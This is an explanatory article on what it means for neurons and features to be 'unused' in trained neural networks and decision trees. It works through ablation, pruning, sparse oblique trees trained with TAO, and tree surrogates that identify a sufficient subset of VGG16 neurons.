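# Unused features and redundant neurons in trained neural networks

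## What does it mean for a feature or a neuron to be unused?

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many small units, called neurons, connected by adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, an algorithm runs the network on examples, measures the error and adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces it. Nobody decides in advance what each neuron is for, and trained networks often seem to have more neurons than they need. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports that most neurons in a classification network have little impact on accuracy when researchers silence them one at a time.

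Calling those neurons "unused" can mean at least five different things, and some of them depend on which inputs someone tried. The same is true of input features, the numbers that a model or one part of it takes in, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image.

### Neurons and layers

A neuron multiplies each of its input features by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. The result is a single number called the neuron's activation. A simple and common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, suppose a ReLU neuron has weights 2 and −1 and no bias. On the features (3, 1), the sum is 5, so the activation is 5 and the neuron is active, or "fires". On (1, 3), the sum is −1, so the activation is 0 and the neuron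 is inactive.

A layer is a set of neurons that all take in the same features. Their activations serve as input features for the next layer, so "input feature" is relative to a place in the network. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) gives the formula for a ReLU layer in a transformer, the design behind current language models, as max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂, where x is the list of input features, W₁ holds the incoming weights of all the neurons, W₂ holds their outgoing weights, and b₁ and b₂ are biases. Each neuron has one fixed set of outgoing weights. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as adding its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer of a transformer takes in and adds to. The neuron affects later layers only through that product.

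Most current language models have replaced ReLU with a gated unit called SwiGLU, one of several that Shazeer tested. *Prox* (2026) lists Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral among the models that use it. A SwiGLU neuron computes two weighted sums of the same features, a gate sum and an input sum. Its activation is Swish(gate sum) × input sum (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025, *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*). Swish(z) is z multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 that rises with z. Its graph resembles ReLU's but dips slightly below zero for negative z. A gate sum of −1 and an input sum of 2 therefore give an activation of about −0.54, where ReLU in place of Swish would give 0. If the gate sum is large and the input sum is well below zero, the activation is strongly negative, and the neuron subtracts its output vector from the residual stream.

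The meaning of "inactive" depends on these details. Ge (2026), in *Partial Gating Improves Language Modeling in MoE Transformers*, trained a language model of 1.03 billion parameters with SwiGLU units and squared-ReLU units (ReLU, then squared) side by side. On held-out text, 85.75% of the squared-ReLU activations were exactly zero, compared with about 0% of the SwiGLU activations. Counting zeros is therefore a sensible way to find inactive neurons in a ReLU network, but it doesn't work in Llama, which uses SwiGLU. Anyone measuring inactivity there has to pick a cutoff for "close enough to zero" and then check that ignoring activations below it barely affects the model's predictions. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, do this for a recent Qwen model by removing the weakest activations from each pass through the network and measuring how much worse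 its predictions get.

### Decision trees

A decision tree passes an input through a series of tests, starting at a single node at the top. Each node sends the input left or right until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. In the most familiar trees, a node tests one feature, such as whether feature 7 is above 0.2. A node in an oblique tree tests a weighted sum of features instead. In a sparse oblique tree, that sum includes only a few features, and all other weights are exactly zero. For example, a node with 1,000 available features might test whether 0.8 times feature 12 minus 0.3 times feature 407 exceeds 1. The other 998 features are unselected at that node.

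Like a node in the tree, a ReLU neuron consists of a weighted sum and a cutoff, so the tree is a natural comparison for the network. People have also trained trees directly on a network's activations. A feature that one node leaves out may have a nonzero weight at another, so "unselected" needs to specify whether it refers to one node or every node in the tree. An input passes only through the nodes on its own path, so a feature used only at other nodes doesn't affect that input's classification, even if its weight there is large.

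### Ablation and pruning

Ablating a neuron means replacing its activation with a value that carries no information about the current input, then seeing what changes. Zero ablation uses zero, and mean ablation uses the neuron's average activation over some set of inputs. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, also describe resample ablation, which uses the activation from another input drawn at random. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls worse performance after ablation a reasonable definition of a component's importance. The same paper is about a known flaw in this definition, which is that other parts of a network can compensate for a removed component.

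Ablation is an experiment, whereas pruning is a permanent change to the network, usually to make it smaller or faster. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) distinguishes unstructured pruning, which removes individual weights anywhere in the network, from structured pruning, which removes whole neurons or larger blocks. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) notes that engineers generally retrain the network after pruning. If the retrained network works as well as before, that doesn't show that the removed neurons were unused, because the remaining neurons may have learned to do their work during retraining.

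### Five senses of "unused"

In the strictest sense, a feature is unused by a node or neuron that multiplies it by exactly zero, because the feature's value then can't affect the result on any possible input. A neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero also has no effect on the output. No other sense of "unused" comes with such a guarantee. However, a connection can have a large weight and still do nothing. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) cites an earlier observation that many of the effective connections between components of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models, went unused across millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), because the two components joined by each connection were never active together.

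A neuron with ordinary weights can be dead, meaning that it is never active on a stated data set. Whether a neuron is dead therefore depends on the data. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (Kutomanov, 2026) characterizes each neuron by the inputs that activate it. In practice, it considers only a chosen sample of inputs, so a neuron counts as dead, always active or identical to another only on that sample.

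Inactivity on one particular input is a much weaker condition. For a ReLU neuron it is an everyday event.

A neuron can also be active and have no effect on the output. Its outgoing weights may be tiny, or later layers may discard what it adds. How often this happens depends on what counts as the output. For example, a classifier's internal scores can shift a lot without changing its answer.

Finally, a neuron can be replaceable because other neurons carry the same signal. If they already supply enough of it that removing the neuron alone changes little, the neuron is redundant. *Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2019) uses "redundant" a little more broadly, for any unit whose activations across a data set are a weighted sum of the activations of other units in its layer. Adjusting the outgoing weights of those other units can then compensate exactly for deleting it. The paper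 distinguishes these units from "prunable" ones, which can be removed without any such adjustment while the network still computes nearly the same function.

### A layer worked by hand

A very small network shows that some of these conditions can hold without others. It has two input features, x₁ and x₂, and one layer of four ReLU neurons. The three inputs in the data are A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (1, 1). The network multiplies each neuron's activation by its outgoing weight, adds up the results to get a score, and outputs "yes" if the score is above 0.5.

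| Neuron | Activation | Outgoing weight | On A | On B | On C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead | ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Twin 1 | ReLU(x₁) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Twin 2 | ReLU(x₁) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rare | ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | −3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Input A scores 1 + 1 = 2, B scores 0, and C scores 1 + 1 − 3 = −1. The answer is therefore "yes" for A and "no" for B and C. Zero ablation gives the following scores and answers.

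| Neurons set to zero | A | B | C | Answers that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, yes | 0, no | −1, no | |
| Dead | 2, yes | 0, no | −1, no | None |
| Twin 1 | 1, yes | 0, no | −2, no | None |
| Twin 2 | 1, yes | 0, no | −2, no | None |
| Rare | 2, yes | 0, no | 2, yes | C |
| Twin 1 and Twin 2 | 0, no | 0, no | −3, no | A |

If we remove one neuron at a time and check only the network's answers, three of the four neurons look unused. But the network needs at least one of the twins. Neurons that are each safe to remove alone are not necessarily safe to remove together, which is why Casper and colleagues treat single and joint removal as different tests.

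The twins are replaceable even though they fire on two of the three inputs, so a replaceable neuron does not have to be dead or inactive. The Rare neuron is inactive on A and B but not dead, and it cannot be replaced because no weighted sum of the other activations equals 0 on A, 0 on B and 1 on C. A neuron can also have no effect on the answer without being replaceable. If the Rare neuron's outgoing weight were +3 instead of −3, C would score 5 with the neuron and 2 without it. The answer would be "yes" both times, but the other neurons still could not reproduce the Rare neuron's signal.

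Removing a replaceable neuron can still do harm, as Casper and colleagues prove with a construction that also works here. If Twin 1 has an outgoing weight of 6 and Twin 2 has one of −4, the weights still add up to 2, so the network computes the same scores as before. The twins are still perfect copies, so either can be replaced by adjusting the other's weight. But without that adjustment, deleting Twin 1 gives input A a score of −4 and changes its answer to "no". Deleting Twin 2 instead gives input C a score of 6 − 3 = 3 and changes its answer to "yes".

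The Dead neuron is inactive on A, B and C, so a constant zero can trivially replace it there. Neither property is guaranteed outside the data set. On a new input, (−1, 0), the Dead neuron has an activation of 1 and the other three have 0. The score is 2 and the answer is "yes", but ablating the neuron changes the answer to "no".

### What the replacement value adds

The ablations in the table all replace an activation with zero. Mean ablation replaces it with its average, which for Twin 1 is 2/3 over the three inputs. Twin 1 is inactive on B, so using the average there adds a signal that the network doesn't normally have on that input. This gives B a score of 0.67 and changes its answer to "yes". Ablating a neuron can therefore change the output even on an input where the neuron was inactive.

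Li and Janson call this spoofing, and separate it from deletion, the loss of information that the component carried. To reduce spoofing, they search for the replacement constant that does the least damage. They tested this on GPT-2-small, an early language model, using sentences that the model has to complete with the right name. They ablated attention heads (the parts that move information between words) and whole layers of neurons. For the median component, the damage under the best constant was 11.1% of the damage under zero ablation and 33.0% of the damage under mean ablation, so most of what zero and mean ablation measured was the effect of the replacement value. These percentages may not carry over to single neurons, which are much smaller components, but the direction of the error should, so a careless ablation can make a dispensable neuron look important.

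### The missing input

The opposite error, mistaking an important neuron for a dispensable one, comes mostly from the choice of inputs. If the inputs were only A and B, the Rare neuron would never be active, and removing it would not change any score or answer. No measurement of activations or outputs on those two inputs could distinguish it from the Dead neuron. Someone who pruned it would report no loss of accuracy, but the network would then get C wrong.

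Including C in a large test set may not help much if the report gives only the average. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) compared models with very different numbers of weights and found that they performed similarly overall but behaved considerably differently on a narrow subset of the data.

Most of the evidence on spare neurons leaves open whether a neuron that can be removed without visible harm is superfluous or the test lacked the inputs that need it. A single new input can show that the network needs a neuron, as (−1, 0) did for the one labeled Dead. But testing alone can't show that a neuron is superfluous, because a neuron that stays silent on any finite list of inputs may still be needed for an input outside that list.

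## How many features does a single decision node in a tree use?

Each decision node in an ordinary decision tree uses one feature. The standard training method, CART (Classification and Regression Trees), introduced in 1984, has each node compare a single feature with a threshold. This limit is set before training, so it doesn't show how many features would have been useful.

Sparse oblique trees are more informative because the training algorithm determines how many features each node uses. In one such tree, each node uses between 32 and 219 of the 400 available features.

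### How CART picks a feature

CART builds a tree from the top down. At each node, it takes the training examples that reach that node and tries every feature, using each midpoint between neighboring values of the feature as a threshold (Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali, 2018, *Alternating Optimization of Decision Trees, with Application to Learning Sparse Oblique Trees*). It keeps the test that leaves the classes least mixed in the two resulting groups, then moves on to the next node and never revisits the choice.

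A common measure of mixing is the Gini impurity, 1 − Σpₖ², where pₖ is the share of a group's examples in class k. A group with only one class has an impurity of 0, and an even mix of two classes has an impurity of 0.5.

As an example, here are eight pieces of fruit with three yes/no features, where 1 means yes.

| Fruit | Yellow | Sour | Sticker | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | lemon |
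| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | lemon |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | lemon |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | lemon |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | apple |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | apple |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | apple |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | apple |

With four lemons and four apples, the impurity before any split is 0.5. The score of a split is the average impurity of its two groups, weighted by their sizes. Splitting on "yellow" puts four lemons and one apple in one group, with an impurity of 1 − (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.32, and three apples in the other, with an impurity of 0. The split's score is therefore 5/8 × 0.32 = 0.20.

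| Feature tested | Fruits with a 1 | Fruits with a 0 | Average impurity | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 4 lemons, 1 apple | 3 apples | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Sour | 4 lemons, 2 apples | 2 apples | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Sticker | 2 lemons, 2 apples | 2 lemons, 2 apples | 0.50 | 0 |

CART therefore tests "yellow" at the top node. The sticker doesn't help separate the fruits here. The three fruits that aren't yellow are all apples, so that branch ends in a leaf. The five yellow fruits go to a second node, where "sour" separates the four lemons from the apple. The finished tree has two decision nodes, and neither tests the sticker.

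At the second node, splitting the five yellow fruits by sticker would reduce the impurity from 0.32 to 0.27, but only because the one apple among them happens to have a sticker. Without the "sour" column, CART would have split on the sticker. So a selected feature can be uninformative, especially at nodes that few examples reach.

Useful features can also score zero. Suppose the class is "yes" when exactly one of two features is 1, and all four combinations are equally common. Splitting on either feature alone leaves an even mix of classes on both sides, so each feature scores zero, like the sticker, even though the two together determine the class.

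### One node, one path or the whole tree

Each node of the fruit tree uses one of the three features, while its longest path and the tree as a whole both use two. On real data, the counts per node, per path and per tree can differ much more. In *On Explaining Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020) trained trees with one feature per node on a large collection of public datasets. For a dataset with 118 features, one of their trees has a depth of 6 and 55 decision nodes. A path in that tree uses at most 6 features and the whole tree at most 55, so at least 63 features are never used. For another dataset, with only 16 features, a different program produced a tree with 2,428 decision nodes. Each node still uses only one feature, but the tree has more than enough nodes to use all 16.

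*Sparse Oblique Decision Trees* (2021) reports that a tree trained on neurons of the image classifier VGG16 uses only 17% of them across all its nodes, so any single node uses at most 17%. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a training method with separate penalties on the number of features in each split and the number in the whole tree.

Even the features on an input's path may not all affect the answer. For example, the path for the yellow apple in the fruit table tests "yellow" and then "sour", and ends at "apple" because the fruit isn't sour. The test on "yellow" is needed to reach that leaf, but the tree outputs "apple" for any fruit that isn't sour, whatever its color.

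Izza and colleagues call such a path redundant and give an example from a well-known teaching dataset about when to play tennis. A tree tests the humidity and then the outlook. The path for a humid, overcast day includes both features, but the tree predicts "play" on every overcast day, whatever the humidity. They also tested two tree-learning programs and found that, on average, 32.1% of the paths in one program's trees and 46.9% in the other's contained at least one unnecessary feature.

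*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022), a longer follow-up by the same three authors, proves that some functions force redundancy on any accurate tree, so poor training isn't the whole explanation. One example is the function that is 1 whenever at least one of m yes/no features is 1. Whichever feature the tree tests first, a 1 settles the answer and a 0 leaves the same problem with one feature fewer. One path must therefore run through m − 1 zeros before it reaches a 1, even though that last feature alone is enough to guarantee the answer. The paper also reports that 55% to 75% of the paths were redundant in published trees from algorithms that search for the best small tree. In one tree, a path was 40 tests long, although five or six features were enough to guarantee its answer.

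So counting the features on a path can overstate how many the answer depends on. But unlike a feature with zero weight, an unnecessary feature on a path still affects the route, because changing it may send the input to a different leaf with the same label.

### Tests on several features

One-feature tests work poorly for some problems. If the class depends on whether x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1, a single oblique node can test exactly that. One-feature nodes can only split the data parallel to an axis, so they have to approximate the sloping boundary with a staircase, and each step requires another node. In a two-feature demonstration in *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees* (Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán, 2025), a tree of one-feature tests needed 15 leaves and had an error of 4%, while an oblique tree had 5 leaves and an error of 2%.

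Despite this advantage, most trees used in practice are not oblique. Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali suggest two reasons. Traditional oblique nodes used every feature, which made them slow and hard to interpret, and they were also hard to train. The usual method adjusted one weight at a time to reduce impurity, but impurity changes only in jumps, when an example crosses the boundary. The method tended to get stuck at poor solutions, and the resulting trees often did worse than one-feature trees of similar size.

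Their alternative is Tree Alternating Optimization, or TAO. It starts from a complete tree, which can come from CART or have random weights, and repeatedly improves the nodes while trying to make the following quantity small:

E = Σₙ L(yₙ, T(xₙ)) + λ Σᵢ ‖wᵢ‖₁

The first sum, the loss, adds up the tree's errors over the training examples, where T(xₙ) is the tree's answer for example n and yₙ is the correct answer. The second sum runs over the decision nodes. Here wᵢ is the list of weights at node i, and its L1 norm, ‖wᵢ‖₁, is the sum of their absolute values. λ sets the size of the penalty on weights relative to errors. There is no penalty at λ = 0, and a large enough λ makes every weight in the tree zero.

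The L1 penalty can make weights exactly zero, whereas a squared penalty only shrinks them. For a single weight w with loss ½(w − a)², the best weight without a penalty is a. Adding the L1 penalty λ|w| makes the best weight zero when a is between −λ and λ, and otherwise moves it from a toward zero by λ. With λ = 0.3, for example, a = 1 gives a weight of 0.7, and a = 0.2 gives exactly 0. A squared penalty of ½λw² would instead give a/(1 + λ), which shrinks 0.2 to about 0.15 and is never zero unless a is. The L1 penalty adds λ to the loss per unit of weight, however small the weight is, so a feature drops out if giving it weight would reduce the original loss by less than that.

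### How Tree Alternating Optimization works

Optimizing all the nodes at once would be very hard, because changing one node changes which examples reach the nodes below it. But each example follows only one path, so if neither of two nodes is a descendant of the other, no example reaches both. The loss is a sum over examples, so it splits into a part that depends on the first node, a part that depends on the second, and a remainder that depends on neither. The penalty is a sum over nodes and splits in the same way. TAO can therefore hold the rest of the tree fixed and optimize the two nodes separately, and it can do the same for all the nodes at one depth. It starts with the deepest level, works up to the root, and then begins again at the bottom.

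At a leaf, the best label is the most common class among the examples that arrive there.

For each example that reaches a decision node, TAO works out what the tree would answer if the example went left and if it went right. For instance, the tree might classify a picture of a bag as "sneaker" if it went left and "bag" if it went right, so TAO gives the picture the temporary label "right". If both answers are wrong or both are correct, the node can't change the error on that example, so TAO leaves it out.

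This leaves an ordinary problem with two classes, left and right, which Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali call the reduced problem. The goal is to find a weighted sum of the features that sends as many of the remaining examples as possible to the side where the tree gets them right, with a penalty of λ for each unit of weight. Minimizing the number of mistakes exactly is intractable in general, so TAO uses a smoother substitute for the error count, such as the one in logistic regression, a standard method for separating two classes with a weighted sum. If TAO accepts new weights only when they improve on the old ones in the reduced problem, E never goes up.

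Sometimes the penalty drives every weight at a node to zero. The test then compares a constant with zero, so every example goes to the same child and the other branch is empty. At the end of training, TAO deletes the node and its empty branch and connects the remaining child to the node above. Deletion happens only then because a branch that is empty in one round can receive examples again in the next.

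On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali started with an oblique CART tree that had 410 decision nodes and a test error of 11.03%. With a weak penalty, TAO reduced the tree to 230 nodes and the error to 5.66%. A stronger penalty left only 37 nodes, with almost the same error, 5.69%. Raising the penalty another ninefold left 16 nodes, but the error rose to 10.19%. The 37-node result suggests that much of the original tree was unnecessary, and the 16-node result suggests that a strong enough penalty also removes useful parts of the tree.

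TAO doesn't guarantee the best possible tree, so which features a node uses, and how many, could depend on the starting tree. On MNIST, though, several weight patterns tended to reappear regardless of the starting tree once the penalty was strong enough.

### Why the root uses more features

With ordinary TAO, nodes near the root tend to use many more features than nodes near the leaves. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán trace this to the number of examples each node receives, and add a second setting, α, to control it. If N examples reach a node, they multiply its penalty by N^α. The quantity to minimize at that node becomes

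(total loss over N examples) + λN^α‖w‖₁

Dividing by N doesn't change which weights are best, and it gives

(average loss per example) + λN^(α−1)‖w‖₁

The effective penalty, which is weighed against the average loss, is therefore λN^(α−1). Ordinary TAO has α = 0, so its effective penalty is λ/N. This is λ/60,000 for a root that receives 60,000 examples, and λ/6,000, or ten times as strong, for a node further down that receives 6,000.

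For example, suppose λ = 100 and moving a feature's weight away from zero reduces the average loss by 0.005 per unit. At the root, the total reduction is 0.005 × 60,000 = 300 per unit of weight, well above the penalty of 100, so the feature gets a nonzero weight. At the lower node, the same average reduction totals only 0.005 × 6,000 = 30, so the weight stays at zero and the node doesn't use the feature.

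This isn't necessarily a mistake, because a weak pattern across 60,000 examples is less likely to be a coincidence than the same pattern across 6,000. But a dense root and sparse lower nodes partly result from how training counts examples, so they are poor evidence that the root's decision needs more features.

When α = 1, the effective penalty is λ at every node. The penalty increases with the number of examples at a node if α is above 1 and decreases if α is below 1. For example, at α = −0.25, the penalty on the node with 6,000 examples is about 18 times as strong as the penalty on the root.

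### Node counts on Fashion-MNIST

Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale pictures of clothing, shoes and bags in ten classes. The features in their trees are the activations of 400 neurons in LeNet-5, a small image classifier. They limited each tree to a depth of 5 and trained it to reproduce the outputs that LeNet-5's later layers compute from those activations.

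The best tree used λ = 0.001 and α = 1. It has 11 decision nodes and 12 leaves, and its test error is 11.7%, only about one percentage point worse than the network's. From the root downward, its nodes use 122, 219, 143, 193, 176, 148, 49, 87, 51, 32 and 66 of the 400 features, an average of about 117, or 29%. Only one node, the second, uses more than half of them.

The one exception, a node that uses 219 of the 400 features, sits directly below the root and receives 34,274 of the 60,000 training pictures, or 57%. So most pictures pass through a node that uses most of the features, even though every other node leaves most of them unused. The counts don't show how many features the tree as a whole ignores. They add up to 1,286, but different nodes can use the same features, so the tree could use all 400 or far fewer.

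Because α = 1 gives every node the same effective penalty, the differences in feature count between nodes partly reflect their tasks. The node that separates sneakers from bags uses 32 features, while the node that separates coats from shirts, which look much more alike, uses 193. The comparison is rough because a strong L1 penalty tends to keep one of two features that carry nearly the same signal and drop the other. A neuron that the sneaker node doesn't use may still distinguish sneakers from bags well.

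In an extended version of the paper, Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán show trees with other settings. All three trees below have 11 decision nodes. The effective penalty at the root follows from the formula with N = 60,000.

| λ and α | Effective penalty at the root | Features at the root | Range over all nodes | Average per node | Nodes using over half | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
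| 0.001 and 1 | 0.0010 | 122 | 32–219 | 117 | 1 | 11.7% |
| 1 and 0.25 | 0.00026 | 253 | 20–262 | 146 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 100 and −0.25 | 0.00011 | 341 | 25–341 | 155 | 5 | 13.0% |

The data and the 400 neurons are the same each time, and the errors are within 1.3 percentage points of one another, yet the share of features the root uses ranges from under a third to 85%. Someone who looked only at the first tree could conclude that the top-level distinction, roughly shoes and bags against other clothing, depends on a minority of the neurons, while someone who looked only at the third could conclude that it depends on nearly all of them. The first tree shows that 122 neurons are enough for the root of an accurate tree, but it doesn't show that the other 278 don't matter.

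The penalty can push the totals much further in both directions. At λ = 1, the number of nonzero parameters falls from around 5,000 when α is −1 to 220 when α is 0.6, and Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán report generally similar test errors over a wide range of settings. But with λ = 100 and α = 0.5, the effective penalty at the root is about 0.4, several hundred times as strong as in the best tree. This leaves the root too few features to split the data, and the tree collapses.

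Some methods take the number of features as an input. *Sparse Oblique Rule Boosting for Simpler Additive Rule Ensembles* (2026), which learns sets of rules instead of a tree, lets the user specify exactly s features for a condition. The algorithm then adjusts the penalty until s weights are nonzero. The user therefore chooses how sparse the condition is, as with TAO, but more directly.

### Fewer features per node, more nodes

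Limiting each node to one feature makes the tree much larger and less accurate on this data. The best CART tree that Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán trained on the same 400 neurons has 5,567 nodes, counting leaves, compared with 23 in the best oblique tree. Its test error is 23.4%, twice the oblique tree's 11.7%.

Most of the gap comes from restricting each node to one feature, rather than from CART's weaker training procedure. A tree trained with TAO under the same restriction did only slightly better than the CART tree, with a test error of 21.8% and 4,400 nodes.

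The CART tree nevertheless uses fewer features than the oblique tree for any single picture. Its depth is 31, so it tests each picture on at most 31 of the 400 features, while a picture that takes the busier branch of the oblique tree is tested on at least 219. Over the whole tree, CART may well use more features, since its thousands of one-feature nodes could together use every neuron.

Results from trees that use only a few features per node suggest that the first few extra features provide much of the benefit. In *Bivariate Decision Trees* (2024), Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán allow two features per node and find that the trees are typically more accurate and much smaller than one-feature trees. A tree's size also depends on how each node splits its feature's values. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) keeps one feature per node but replaces the single threshold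 with a flexible curve, so that one node can, for example, send both very low and very high values to the same side. An ordinary tree would need at least two nodes testing the same feature to do that.

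## What do trees trained on a network's neurons reveal about the network?

A tree trained on a network's neurons can identify a small group that is enough for the network to give nearly the same answers. In *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*, Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov found such a group in VGG16, an image classifier. The group contains 1,366 of the 8,192 neurons in one layer, or 17%. The experiment doesn't show that the other 83% are unused, because a network can use neurons it doesn't need.

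The paper came out as a preprint in 2021, in a journal in 2023 and as a short workshop version in 2024. Hada warns on a personal website that many figures in the journal version are mislabeled and that the preprint has the correct ones. This matters because the main result appears as a figure.

### Replacing the end of a network with a tree

Hada and colleagues write the network as f(x) = g(F(x)), where F turns a picture x into a list of activations and g turns that list into a class. In VGG16, F consists of 13 convolutional layers. Each neuron in a convolutional layer takes input from a small patch of the layer below, and the layer applies each filter, a set of weights, at every position. The last convolutional layer has 512 filters at 16 positions each, which makes 8,192 neurons. In the three layers of g, every neuron takes input from all the neurons in the layer before it.

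To build the tree, they run each training picture through F, record the activations, and use TAO to train a sparse oblique tree that predicts the picture's class from those activations. The tree then stands in for g. They train it on the correct classes rather than the network's predictions, but this makes little difference, since VGG16 classifies 99.8% of the training pictures correctly.

Keeping F makes classification much easier for the tree. The 37-node tree for MNIST takes raw pixels as features and has a test error of 5.69%. A tree trained on 800 neurons of a LeNet5 network that classifies the same digits has only 13 decision nodes and an error of 1.67%.

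### The VGG16 trees

Hada and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained VGG16, training it further to sort 64-by-64-pixel color pictures into 16 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The classes include goldfish, lions, school buses and coral reefs. Each class has 1,000 pictures for training, 100 for choosing settings and 200 for testing. The fine-tuned network gets 6.79% of the 3,200 test pictures wrong, or about 217.

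They then trained oblique trees with different values of the penalty λ, and one CART tree.

| Classifier | Neurons used | Nodes, counting leaves | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16's own final layers | up to 8,192 | | 6.79% |
| Oblique tree, λ = 0.01 | 4,423 (54%) | 51 | 7.62% |
| Oblique tree, λ = 1 | 1,366 (17%) | 39 | 7.90% |
| Oblique tree, λ = 33 | 408 (5%) | 31 | 9.56% |
| CART tree | 619 (8%) | 1,381 | 21.24% |

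The tree with λ = 1 serves as the stand-in for g. It makes about 36 more errors than the network on the 3,200 test pictures, and 6,826 neurons (83%) have zero weight at every node.

As on Fashion-MNIST, that percentage depends heavily on the penalty. The three oblique trees leave 46%, 83% and 95% of the neurons unselected, though their test errors differ by less than two percentage points. The most accurate tree selects more than half of the neurons, so the 83% figure doesn't measure how many neurons VGG16 could do without.

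The smallest tree has one leaf per class, and its branches seem to group classes by the pictures' backgrounds more than by the objects. One branch holds warplanes, airliners, school buses, fire engines and sports cars. Another holds container ships, speedboats, killer whales, bald eagles and coral reefs. Hada and colleagues suggest that the network may therefore misclassify an object in an unusual setting, such as a bald eagle on a road, but they didn't test this. If they are right, some neurons that respond to the eagle itself could look dispensable on ordinary photographs but matter for the eagle on the road.

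### Running VGG16 on the selected neurons

A tree trained on a network's activations may rely on signals that the network does not use, so the neurons it selects are primarily evidence about the tree. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) showed that the information a network's neurons encode is not the same as the information the network uses. The same caution applies to the method in *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025), which trains trees on neuron activations to find rules for when an image contains a given concept. An accurate rule shows that the concept can be read from those neurons, but the network may not use that information.

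Hada and colleagues acknowledge this problem and addressed it by testing the network itself. They set the activations of all 6,826 unselected neurons to zero, left the other 1,366 unchanged, and passed the result to g without retraining it. The network gave almost every picture the same class as before, in both the training and test sets.

This is much stronger evidence than silencing neurons one at a time. In the four-neuron network from the first section, removing either twin alone was safe, but removing both changed an answer. Here 6,826 neurons were removed at once, so they can't have compensated for one another's absence. At least on these pictures, the remaining 1,366 must be enough for g to pick the class. Nobody retrained g, so it couldn't have learned to compensate for the missing neurons.

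Replacing activations with zero isn't a serious worry either. Li and Janson found that zero ablation tends to exaggerate damage, so it could make spare neurons look important, but here there was almost no damage. ReLU neurons are often at zero already, though, and setting those to zero changes nothing. The test therefore altered fewer than 6,826 activations on a typical picture, and Hada and colleagues don't report how many fewer.

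They conclude that many of the network's weights may be redundant as well as its neurons. This follows directly for the weights leading out of the layer. Each of the 8,192 neurons feeds 4,096 neurons in the next layer, so silencing the 6,826 unselected neurons makes about 28 million of 33.6 million weights irrelevant. It doesn't follow for the weights in the filters, because all 16 positions of a filter share the same weights. An engineer can delete a filter only if all 16 of its neurons are unselected. The 1,366 selected neurons could include at least two from each of the 512 filters, in which case no filter could be deleted even though 83% of the neurons are unselected.

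LeNet5 gave a similar result, but with a smaller share of unselected neurons. The tree chosen for it leaves out 295 of the layer's 800 neurons, or 37%, and LeNet5 also classifies nearly as well without them. The tree is also a looser match for the network. Its error rate is only about one percentage point higher than LeNet5's (1.67% compared with 0.61%), but that means about 167 mistakes on 10,000 test digits instead of 61.

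### Redirecting the network's answers

The trees also helped Hada and colleagues find neurons that can change the network's answer. Each node in these trees computes a weighted sum of the neurons' activations and sends a picture right if the sum is positive and left if it is negative. ReLU activations are never negative, so neurons with positive weights can only push a picture right, and neurons with negative weights can only push it left.

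For example, suppose a node has a weight of 0.8 on one neuron and −0.6 on another, and their activations are 2 and 1. The total is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1, so the picture goes right. If the first activation becomes zero, the total is −0.6, and the picture goes left. Making changes like this at every node on the way to the "bald eagle" leaf sends any picture there. Hada and colleagues call this set of changes a mask. Their masks also add a small amount to the neurons whose weights favor the desired direction, in case those neurons are all inactive.

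A mask is guaranteed to work only in the tree, but the masks also worked in VGG16. When Hada and colleagues applied a mask to the activations and passed them to g, they could make the network assign pictures of every kind to any one of the 16 classes. Masks meant to stop the network from ever predicting a particular class worked well overall, but better for some classes than others. A mask needs to control only about 200 of the 8,192 neurons in VGG16, and about 40 of the 800 in LeNet5.

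These results show that g responds to the neurons in the masks, so the link between those neurons and the classes isn't just a correlation that the tree uses. The results are weaker evidence about how the network normally classifies pictures. Hada and colleagues point out that replacing every activation with one fixed list of numbers would also produce the same class for every picture. Setting some neurons to unusual values can force an answer even if other neurons also help determine the answer on an ordinary picture.

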